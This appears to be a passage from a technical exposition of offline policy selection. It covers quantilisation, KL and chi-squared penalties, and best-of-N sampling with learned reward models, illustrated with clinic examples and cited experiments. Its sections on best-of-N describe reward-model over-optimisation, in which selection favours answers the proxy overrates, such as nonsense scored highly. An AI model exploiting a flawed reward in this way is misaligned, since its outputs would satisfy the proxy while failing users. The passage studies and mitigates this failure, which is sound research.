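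The guarantee for the tournament requires new prompts and candidate answers to come from the same distributions as those in the log. It also assumes that the labels have no errors and that the set of possible reward functions is simple enough to learn comparisons from. Under these conditions, an answer that is probably good can be a better choice than the one with the highest lower confidence bound.

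## Staying close to the logged behaviour

A lower confidence bound needs a margin for every action, and there is no agreed way to compute one for a large neural network. Many methods instead limit how far the new policy may depart from the logging policy. They need only one measure of the proxy's accuracy, which is its average error on the kinds of choice in the log.

### How errors grow with distance from the log

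Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the logging policy, so that $\epsilon^2 = \sum_a \mu(a)(\hat r_a - r_a)^2$. A new policy $\pi$ gives the actions different probabilities, so its average error can be larger. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much larger. It states that a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,|\hat r_a - r_a| = \sum_a \sqrt{\mu(a)}\,|\hat r_a - r_a| \cdot \frac{\pi(a)}{\sqrt{\mu(a)}} \le \epsilon \sqrt{C} , \qquad C = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} .$$

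$C$ is the average of the ratio $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$ over the actions the new policy takes. It equals 1 if the new policy copies the logging policy, and $1/\mu(a)$ if it always takes action $a$. When there are contexts, $C$ also averages over them, whereas the coefficient $C^*$ uses the largest ratio.

If $\epsilon = 0.01$, the average error is at most 0.01 at $C = 1$, 0.1 at $C = 100$ and 1 at $C = 10{,}000$. The last limit is useless for rewards between 0 and 1, but the error can reach it. Suppose the logging policy takes one action once in 10,000 times, and the proxy rates that action at 1 instead of 0 but is exact for every other action. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and a policy that always takes this action has an error of 1. A greedy search would find the action immediately, even though testing the proxy on typical logged choices would hardly ever reveal the fault.

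In the dose example, the straight line has no error at any logged dose, so $\epsilon = 0$. Any policy that keeps to doses 0 to 3 gets exactly the reward the line predicts. Dose 10 has a logged probability of zero, so $C$ is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

The inequality also limits regret. The greedy policy $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a proxy value as any other policy $\pi'$, so

$$V(\pi') - V(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi')} + \epsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} .$$

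Greedy selection does nothing to keep the last term small. A search that considers only policies with $C \le 100$ loses at most 0.2 relative to the best of them. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to sampling a language model's answers and prove that growth with $\sqrt C$ is unavoidable. For any method and any attainable $C$ of at least 16, there is a problem where the regret relative to a policy with that coverage is at least $\tfrac14 \epsilon \sqrt C$.

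For a single action in a plain bandit, this limit resembles the margin in the LCB algorithm. Since $\mu(a)$ is roughly $n_a/N$, the limit $\epsilon/\sqrt{\mu(a)}$ is about $\epsilon\sqrt{N}/\sqrt{n_a}$, which shrinks with the number of records $n_a$ in the same way. Unlike a margin based only on counts, $\epsilon$ also includes errors from a badly fitted model.

Measuring $\epsilon$ is hard because the squared error on held-out records includes the noise in the rewards. For a treatment that works half the time, that noise has a variance of about 0.25, while an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared error.

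### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a very simple way to limit the ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method, called quantilisation, as choosing at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution of actions. With a log, the base distribution is the logging policy:

1. Rank the actions by their proxy values.
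2. Go down the list until the logged probabilities add up to a chosen fraction $q$, counting only part of the last action's probability if necessary.
3. Choose among these actions in proportion to the probabilities counted.

The last step divides each counted probability by $q$, so $\pi(a) \le \mu(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \mu(a)\, c(a) .$$

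Choosing from the top 10% of logged behaviour therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as copying the log, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. This holds even if nobody has identified the harm.

No other policy with the same guarantee has a higher proxy value. If a policy gave some action $a$ a probability above $\mu(a)/q$, a cost that fell on that action alone would break the limit. So every policy with this guarantee gives each action a probability of at most $\mu(a)/q$. To maximise the proxy value, a policy gives each action this maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities sum to 1, with the last action getting whatever remains.

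The ratio is at most $1/q$, so $C$ is at most $1/q$ and the average error is at most $\epsilon/\sqrt q$. Which limit is tighter depends on the errors. If $q = 0.01$ and every action has an error of 0.01, the cost limit is 1 and the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is 0.1. With the same $q$, if one logged choice in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the cost limit is 0.01 and the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is still 0.1.

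The clinic's original log has 200 patients on A, 40 on B and 4 on C. Quantilising it gives these results:

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing C | Estimated success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the log) | 0.016 | 0.594 | 0.589 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.605 | 0.595 |
| 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| 0.02 | 0.820 | 0.723 | 0.477 |
| 0.016 or less | 1 | 0.750 | 0.450 |

At first, reducing $q$ moves patients from B to A, which helps. Further reductions move patients from A to C, and the true success rate falls while the estimate keeps rising. Quantilisation limits the damage at each $q$ but doesn't determine how far to reduce $q$.

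A quantiliser doesn't guarantee an improvement on the logged behaviour, and its protection depends on how safe that behaviour was. If the doctors gave a seriously harmful treatment to one patient in 1,000, a clinic using $q = 0.01$ could give it to one in ten. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

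The limit can become much weaker over a long series of choices because the ratios multiply. If a policy makes ten separate choices with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as in the log. Harm that adds up over the choices still rises at most tenfold, but harm that depends on the whole sequence may rise far more. Jiang and Xie describe the same multiplication in reweighted estimates for sequences. To keep the combined ratio below 3 over ten steps, each step's ratio must stay near 1.1, which allows very little change from the logged behaviour.

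*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the proxy can also underestimate the true reward. Suppose the proxy's average overestimation under the logged behaviour is at most $k$. If it never underestimates an action, a quantiliser's true reward is at least its proxy value minus $k/q$. If it can underestimate by up to $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $(1-q)c/q$, because underestimates can cancel out large overestimates in the average. If neither kind of error has a limit, only copying the logged behaviour keeps a guarantee. A small $\epsilon$ is more informative than a small average error because squared errors cannot cancel.

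Carey also tested quantilisation on three control tasks with a deliberately poor proxy. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent that maximised this proxy fell over. The quantilisers learned by imitating the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They beat the proxy-maximising agents on all three tasks, but did somewhat worse on two of them than agents that imitated all the demonstrations. On the hopping task, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than full imitation, while larger values of $q$ made little difference.

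The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The theory assumes that the quantiliser can sample exactly from the best part of the base distribution, but Carey's quantiliser had to learn that part from few examples. The top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is only 38 demonstrations. The pinball task, the only one that met the conditions of the guarantee, had 380 demonstrations in total.

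### KL and chi-squared penalties

A penalty can discourage departures from the log without setting a fixed cap. The most common choice is KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. The clinic then chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r_a - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} ,$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more caution. The solution multiplies each logged probability by an exponential of the proxy value and rescales the results to add up to 1:

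$$\pi(a) \propto \mu(a)\, e^{\hat r_a/\beta} .$$

The chi-squared penalty uses the average ratio itself:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r_a - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(C - 1) .$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability between two actions in use must bring no gain, so $\hat r_a - \beta\,\pi(a)/\mu(a)$ must equal the same constant $\lambda$ for both. Hence

$$\pi(a) = \mu(a)\, \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r_a - \lambda}{\beta}\right) ,$$

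with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now rises in a straight line with the proxy, and actions with low enough estimates get no probability.

If proxy values span a range of $R$, the KL solution can multiply an action's logged probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$, and the chi-squared solution by at most $1 + R/\beta$. The chi-squared limit holds because the ratios of new to logged probability average 1 under the logging policy and differ from one another by at most $R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000 for KL and 11 for chi-squared. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, the chi-squared policy's average error is therefore at most 0.033. The same calculation for the KL policy gives a limit of 1.48, which is more than the largest possible error.

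*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with four actions to show that a KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation even with a larger $\beta$. The example can be adapted to a clinic with 10,000 records of back patients. Each patient had a 1 in 2 chance of getting a standard treatment, which works half the time, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting each of two new treatments, X and Y. The other patients got a treatment that never works. The clinic knows that one of X and Y always works and the other never does, but not which. About 37% of such logs contain neither X nor Y, so the fitted model may give Y a reward of 1 and X a reward of 0 when the reverse is true.

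No method could reliably discover X from such a log, but the clinic can still get 0.5 from the standard treatment. Suppose it also sees neck patients, who received one of two treatments with equal probability. The log is long enough to estimate the treatments' success rates accurately as 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives the loss when the model is wrong about X and Y, relative to the standard treatment for back patients and the better treatment for neck patients.

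| β | KL, back | KL, neck | Chi-squared, back | Chi-squared, neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.0001 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.0002 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0 |

With a chi-squared penalty, a $\beta$ of 0.05 or 0.02 works for both groups. With a KL penalty, a $\beta$ small enough to exploit the reliable difference between the neck treatments results in many or all of the back patients getting Y, because the logarithm in the penalty is only slightly larger for an extremely rare action than for a rare one. At $\beta = 0.05$, giving every back patient Y has a KL penalty of only 0.495, less than its false gain of 0.5 in estimated reward over the standard treatment. The chi-squared penalty for the same policy is about 500.

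Huang and colleagues' four actions alone don't prove that every KL penalty fails. Their argument for that example covers $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, where $n$ is the size of the log, or about 0.054 here. The table shows a fairly small loss for back patients at 0.10. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to all values of $\beta$, and the neck patients illustrate how a second demand on $\beta$ can rule out the values that would otherwise be safe. (Heavy-tailed proxy rewards defeat a KL penalty in another way, by allowing a huge proxy reward at almost no divergence.)

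The error-transfer inequality explains why the chi-squared penalty works. Its solution $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised value, so for any comparison policy $\pi'$ with average ratio $C'$,

$$V(\pi') - V(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon\sqrt{C'} + \frac{\beta}{2} C' + \Big(\epsilon\sqrt{\hat C} - \frac{\beta}{2}\hat C\Big) ,$$

where $\hat C$ is the average ratio of $\hat\pi$. The bracket is the chosen policy's possible overestimation minus its penalty. Its largest possible value is $\epsilon^2/(2\beta)$, however far the policy strays from the log. Hence

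$$V(\pi') - V(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon\sqrt{C'} + \frac{\beta}{2} C' + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta} .$$

The middle term is the loss from caution, and the last is the possible loss from over-optimisation. Setting $\beta = \epsilon/\sqrt{C'}$ balances them best and gives a limit of $2\epsilon\sqrt{C'}$. Like the LCB guarantee, this limit depends on how well the log covers a good policy, not on how well it covers the others.

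Huang and colleagues prove a result of the same form for language models trained on recorded preferences between pairs of answers. Such data only show differences in reward, so their $\epsilon$ measures errors in those differences. Their method modifies the formula of an existing training method by adding the ratio to its logarithm, which amounts to using both penalties at once. The KL penalty keeps every action's probability above zero, which their derivation requires, and the chi-squared penalty protects against over-optimisation.

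The guarantee assumes that the set of policies includes the best penalised one. It also requires a suitable $\beta$, and the ideal value depends on the unknown coverage of the policy the decision-maker wants to match. If the decision-maker sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\epsilon$, the limit on regret grows with $C'$ instead of $\sqrt{C'}$. For a policy with $C' = 100$, this could make the limit several times larger.

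### Buckman and colleagues' experiments

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues compared the two approaches to pessimism. Their uncertainty-aware methods subtract a data-dependent margin for each action, as LCB does. Their proximal methods subtract a penalty for the distance between the new policy and the observed behaviour, measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities.

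Buckman and colleagues show that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that gives every action the largest possible margin, however many records it has. In a bandit, the penalty for moving a patient from one treatment to another is then the same amount, $\alpha$, for any two treatments. In the clinic example, no value of $\alpha$ does as well as LCB, which gets a true success rate of 0.60 because it penalises C's estimate more than A's, which is more reliable. If $\alpha$ is below 0.15, all patients move to C and the rate is 0.45. Between 0.15 and 0.20, only B's patients move to C, and the rate is 0.573. Above 0.20, no patients move, so the clinic copies the log and the rate is 0.589.

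Buckman and colleagues first ran experiments on a grid of 64 squares, with four possible moves from each. Every move gave a reward of 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability, and one move in five went in a random direction. The logs contained 2,000 moves, made by policies that ranged from random to optimal. A second set of logs ranged from one move to 200,000, and the logging policy acted at random half the time. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

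- The greedy method did well when the logged moves were varied and poorly when they came from a nearly fixed policy, and it approached the best policy as the log grew.
- Imitation did only as well as the policy that produced the log.
- The proximal method improved somewhat on imitation but did not approach the best policy, even with the longest logs.
- The uncertainty-aware method approached the best policy and did better than the others overall.

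They then used four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games, with logs of 500,000 steps. The logging policies ranged from a trained, near-optimal player to a random one. The proximal method was the only pessimistic method tested, because they knew of no sound way to compute uncertainty for a neural network. It matched a near-optimal player when the log came from one, and improved on the logged behaviour when the log was more varied. The greedy method did well only with varied logs. In the game Freeway, however, the proximal method barely improved on imitation, while the greedy method was nearly optimal when the logging policy was moderately random.

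These results fit the theory, but the MinAtar experiments had only three trials per setting, and Buckman and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties with a small manual search. They point out that tuning $\alpha$ normally requires trying policies in the real environment, which someone with only a log cannot do. They expected uncertainty-aware methods to make proximal ones obsolete, but distance penalties have remained the usual approach.

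In the same experiments, Buckman and colleagues informally observed that performance often rose early in training and later collapsed, and that it swung widely from one update to the next. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern if the number of training steps measures selection pressure, but training errors may also have contributed. The experiments needed about 250,000 adjustments of the network per update to avoid instability, and networks that were too small did much worse.

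Stopping training at the peak would help, but finding the peak requires the true reward. Buckman and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the number of steps in advance and training for a long time, so that researchers do not report a lucky early result as a method's normal performance. A clinic could still stop early as a precaution, but it would not know whether it had stopped too soon.

### What caution costs

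All these methods reduce to imitating the log if they are strong enough. Quantilisation copies the log at $q = 1$, and the KL and chi-squared policies approach it as $\beta$ grows. Buckman and colleagues' proximal method becomes imitation at a finite strength. Imitation is safe if the people who produced the log chose good actions, but it ignores the recorded rewards. Buckman and colleagues describe a log with a few expert records and many random ones. Adding random records makes imitation worse, while an uncertainty-aware method can keep following the expert.

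A fixed penalty also keeps causing losses after the uncertainty has gone. The neck treatments succeed 50% and 60% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.10$ the KL policy loses 0.027 however much data is collected. A total-variation penalty with $\alpha$ above 0.10 would leave half the patients on the worse treatment forever. LCB avoids this because its margins shrink as records accumulate. Reducing $\beta$ as the log grows has a similar effect, but the right rate of reduction depends on how quickly the proxy's error falls.

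Staying close to the logged behaviour can severely limit the use of a good action, even when the proxy is exactly right. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the chi-squared policy can multiply an action's probability by at most 11. A treatment that the doctors gave once in 1,000 times would therefore go to at most 1.1% of patients, even if it always worked. To give it to nearly everyone, the clinic would need a $\beta$ of about 0.001.

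Sometimes ignoring the rewards altogether is the best use of a log. Suppose the logging policy takes the best action with probability $p$ above one half, so that $C^* = 1/p$ is below 2. The most common action in the log can then be wrong only if the best action has no more than half of the $N$ records. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret of choosing the most common action is at most

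$$\big(4p(1-p)\big)^{N/2} .$$

With $p = 0.8$ and 100 records, this limit is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. For the same log, the LCB guarantee for two actions with $\delta = 0.01$ is 0.55. With $p = 0.55$, choosing the most common action needs more data, but the limit falls to 0.007 at 1,000 records.

LCB cannot match this because it also uses the recorded rewards, which are noisy. Suppose two treatments succeed about half the time, and the better one, whose success rate is 0.01 higher, has two-thirds of 1,000 records. The most common treatment is then almost certain to be the better one, but LCB with $\delta = 0.05$ picks the worse one about 16% of the time, at an average loss of 0.0016.

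Wider margins would bring LCB closer to the majority choice, but they do harm when the best action is less common. Write the margin as $\sqrt{L/n_a}$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for $C^* = 1.5$ there is a two-armed bandit where LCB's regret is at least of the order of

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\sqrt L}{N}, \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right) e^{-32L} .$$

For this to fall exponentially with the size of the log, $L$ must grow in proportion to $N$. But for $C^* = 6$ there is another bandit where the regret is at least of order $\sqrt{L/N}$, capped at a constant. If $L$ grows in proportion to $N$, this lower bound does not shrink as the log grows.

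The majority choice works only if the best action is the most common one in the log. If doctors gave the best treatment to 40% of patients and a worse one to 60%, a longer log makes the wrong choice more certain. In contextual problems, the majority choice can fail even when $C^*$ is below 2, as in the example of adults and children. For any $C^*$ between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case in which choosing the most common action in each situation gives a regret of at least $C^* - 1$, however long the log.

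## Choosing among a language model's answers with a learned reward

In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is greedy selection in a contextual bandit, where the prompt is the context $x$ and each possible answer $y$ is an action. The score $\hat r(x,y)$ is a proxy for the true reward $r(x,y)$, which might be whether the answer is correct or how much people like it.

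The log is the set of judgements used to train the reward model. Typically, people saw two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. Hardly any new answer matches a recorded one, so the reward model has to generalise, as the clinic's straight line did for doses. The base model, which is the language model before any selection, corresponds to the logging policy because the judged answers usually come from it or a similar model. It gives answer $y$ the probability $\mu(y \mid x)$.

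Unlike the clinic, the system can generate any number of new candidate answers, but it has no access to their true rewards. Increasing $N$ is therefore an easy way to add selection pressure, but it adds no information about which answers are good.

### A measurement with a simulated judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true reward changes with selection pressure. Enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people, and its score counted as the true reward. The experiment had three steps:

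1. The base model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing.
2. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the comparisons.
3. They selected answers with each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to score higher. They then recorded the gold scores.

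They measured selection pressure by the KL divergence from the base model, which for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence and the base model's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) , \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d) ,$$

where each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$.

The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when $N$ is about 150 and falls to 0.66 at $N = 60{,}000$. The whole gain disappears only when $N$ reaches about 24 million, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$. Gao and colleagues chose the parabola using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

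Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more comparisons also reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the base model, so it worked much like stopping early. This result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, because independent normal noise would not have caused one. However, their argument does not rule out noise that is larger for some answers than for others, which also caused over-optimisation in the bandit with rare poor arms. More comparisons helped, which suggests that part of the failure was regressional. Larger proxies also did better with the same number of comparisons, so poor fit was probably another cause.

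The gold model limits what the experiment can show about human judgement. It was perfectly consistent and had the same architecture as the proxies, which may have made it easier to imitate than people are. A bad answer that both the gold model and the proxy scored highly would also have counted as good. The shape of the curves is therefore more informative than the exact size of the fall.

Later experiments use questions with checkable answers instead of a gold model. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with 512 answers to each from three language models. As $N$ grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs without a simulated judge, though with some stronger reward models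 accuracy keeps rising.

### The regret bound for best-of-N

Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound on regret. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. Let $C$ be the average ratio between a comparison policy's probabilities and the base model's, as in the previous section. With rewards between 0 and 1 and constants dropped, the regret of best-of-N relative to the comparison policy is at most

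$$\frac{C \log(1/\epsilon)}{N} + \epsilon\sqrt{N} ,$$

provided that $N$ is at least about $C\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The second term follows from the error-transfer inequality. Best-of-N can only return an answer it drew, so it makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as the base model does. Its average ratio is therefore at most $N$, and its average error is at most $\epsilon\sqrt N$.

The first term covers the risk that none of the $N$ answers is as good as the comparison policy's. One way to imitate that policy is to accept or reject the base model's answers one at a time. If that policy's ratio to the base model never exceeded $M$, each answer could be accepted with probability $1/M$, and $M\log(1/\epsilon)$ answers would all be rejected with probability about $\epsilon$. At most a share $C/M$ of the comparison policy's answers can have a ratio above $M$, and setting $M = N/\log(1/\epsilon)$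 gives the first term. Best-of-N does at least as well as this imitation by the reward model's scores, because it picks the highest-scoring of the same answers.

With $C = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the logarithm is 4.6 and the bound is as follows:

| N | Too few good answers | Reward model's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
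| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is lowest near $N = 440$. At $N = 10{,}000$ it reaches 1, the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. The actual regret at that point could still be close to zero if the reward model ranks the best answers correctly. Because this calculation omits the bound's constants, 440 is not a recommended setting.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can incur the regret in the second term. For each $N$ above some constant, there is a problem where the regret is at least of order $\epsilon\sqrt N$, up to logarithms. For example, suppose one answer in $N$ scores just above 0.5 but is really worth $\epsilon\sqrt N$ less, and every other answer has a correct score of 0.5. The root-mean-square error is exactly $\epsilon$, but best-of-N draws at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time and then returns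 it.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 2{,}500$, one answer in 2,500 is overrated by 0.5, and the regret is about 0.32. On the same problem, the regret is 0.02 for best-of-100 and 0.49 for best-of-10,000. It cannot exceed 0.5 on this problem. The bound keeps growing with $N$ because it allows for a different worst problem at each $N$.

With the best choice of $N$, the bound grows as $\epsilon^{2/3}$, and a second lower bound shows that no choice of $N$ can improve on this rate in the worst case. The lower bound for any method, $\tfrac14\epsilon\sqrt C$, is proportional to $\epsilon$. Making the reward model 1,000 times as accurate would therefore improve the guarantee for best-of-N about 100-fold and the best possible guarantee 1,000-fold.

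Best-of-N has a much better guarantee when the comparison policy's ratio never exceeds some limit $C_\infty$. The first term of the bound is then $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, which shrinks exponentially in $N$. With $C_\infty = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.08 at $N = 46$. The ratio can be limited in this way for questions with right and wrong answers. If a tenth of the base model's answers are correct, a policy that gives only those answers makes each of them ten times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 10.

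For other kinds of reward, the largest ratio can be far above the average. Suppose the comparison policy gives a brilliant answer 3% of the time, the base model gives it once in 10,000 times, and the two otherwise agree. The ratio for that answer is 300, but the average ratio $C$ is about 10.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Best-of-N has only one setting, so drawing more answers to find a good one also makes the selection more aggressive. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It samples from the chi-squared policy of the previous section without retraining the language model:

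1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta)$ over the answers is 1. These values are the answers' weights.
3. Go through the answers in turn and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, $(1-\lambda)/\beta$. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if all fail.

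(The published algorithm draws a fresh batch for the third step, but the experiments reused the first one.)

Suppose the base model writes five kinds of answer equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and $\beta = 0.1$. The threshold is 0.5, and the weights are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The algorithm therefore returns the highest-scoring kind 80% of the time and the second-highest 20% of the time.

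Now suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores at 1. Its weight is about 5, so the algorithm returns it about 0.5% of the time, even if $N$ is very large. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always does.

For $C = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best $\beta$ is about 0.003, and the limit for the exact chi-squared policy is $2\epsilon\sqrt C$, or about 0.06. This is well below the 0.31 for best-of-N, though dropping the constants makes the comparison rough. The algorithm also needs more answers, about 3,300 by its formula without constants. Huang and colleagues prove that when the number of draws $N$ is below about $1/\epsilon$, any method that only samples and scores answers has a regret of order $1/N$ on some problem, so some need for many answers is unavoidable.

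They call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", meaning that its guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows. If its actual performance starts above the guaranteed level, it can fall, but not below that level. The user still has to choose $\beta$.

### Where best-of-N did as well

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, 512 harder problems from the MATH collection, and about 200 college-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They combined small language models with four reward models and generated about 20,000 answers to each question. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy from the base model's, with $N = 8{,}192$ and the best $\beta$ they found.

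| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

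Pessimism helped most with OASST, the smallest reward model. With the larger Llama-RM and ARMO-RM, best-of-N did about as well as pessimism or better, and it was clearly better with ARMO-RM and Mistral-7B. Across the three tasks and four base models, best-of-N did worse than the base model in nine of the 11 combinations with OASST and in none of the 33 with other reward models.

The comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but fixed $N$ at a very high value. They found that the two methods performed similarly when $N was well chosen. They attribute this to every answer being either right or wrong, the case where best-of-N has its better guarantee. They also ran a small test on open-ended prompts, with another language model as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate the methods. The experiments therefore show that pessimism protects against a weak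 reward model, but not that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N.

### Win rate instead of average reward

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N than the 2025 analysis, which Block also co-wrote. It uses win rate instead of average reward. Win rate is the probability that the chosen answer is better than a random answer from the base model, with ties counting half. The paper measures the reward model's error by $\epsilon_p$, which is how often the reward model picks the wrong one of two answers from the base model. Doubling every score would change the squared error, but not $\epsilon_p$ or which answer best-of-N selects.

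Let $E_M$ be the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the base model's. With constants dropped, the loss in win rate is at most

$$(M + N)\,\epsilon_p + E_M + e^{-N/M}$$

for any $M$. If $\epsilon_p = 0.001$ and the comparison policy's ratio never exceeds 10, then $E_{10} = 0$ and the bound is about 0.08 at $N = 69$. At $N = 1{,}000$ it exceeds 1, so best-of-N can still over-optimise. But Sriraman and Block prove that no method that only samples and scores answers can improve on the guarantee for a well-tuned $N$ by more than a logarithmic factor.

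This does not contradict the earlier result, because a rare but large error can greatly reduce average reward while barely changing the win rate. Suppose 99% of the base model's answers are worth 0.1, and the rest are worth either 0.2 or 1. Returning an answer worth 0.2 instead of one worth 1 lowers the reward by 0.8, but changes the win rate by at most 0.01. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in both analyses.

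The disagreement therefore concerns only graded rewards. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually a more natural measure than average reward, because the training data only records which answer people preferred. That seems reasonable for comparing styles of writing. In medical advice, a dangerous answer is much worse than a clumsy one, but both count as losses in a win rate. Average reward is a better measure there, so the weaker guarantee for best-of-N still matters.

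They also propose a way to prevent over-optimisation at large $N$: draw $N$ answers and return a random one from the highest-scoring $N/M$. This is quantilisation with $q = 1/M$, using the base model as the base distribution. A larger $N$ no longer makes the selection more aggressive, and the bound becomes

$$M\epsilon_p + E_M + \frac1N .$$

In the example above, with $M = 10$, this is 0.011 at $N = 1{,}000$. They prove that the chi-squared policy's regret in win rate can be many times this rule's, even with the best $\beta$. As with best-of-N, someone still has to choose $M$.

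### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to each answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The network's error on a new answer then measures how unfamiliar the answer is, and the system returns the answer with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \text{prediction error} .$$

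This resembles a lower confidence bound, but nothing guarantees that the penalised score is below the true reward. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-N only in a simplified linear setting.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model. They trained the small network on answers to GSM8K questions, then also used it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

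| Selection by | GSM8K: best, N = 512 | MATH-500: best, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

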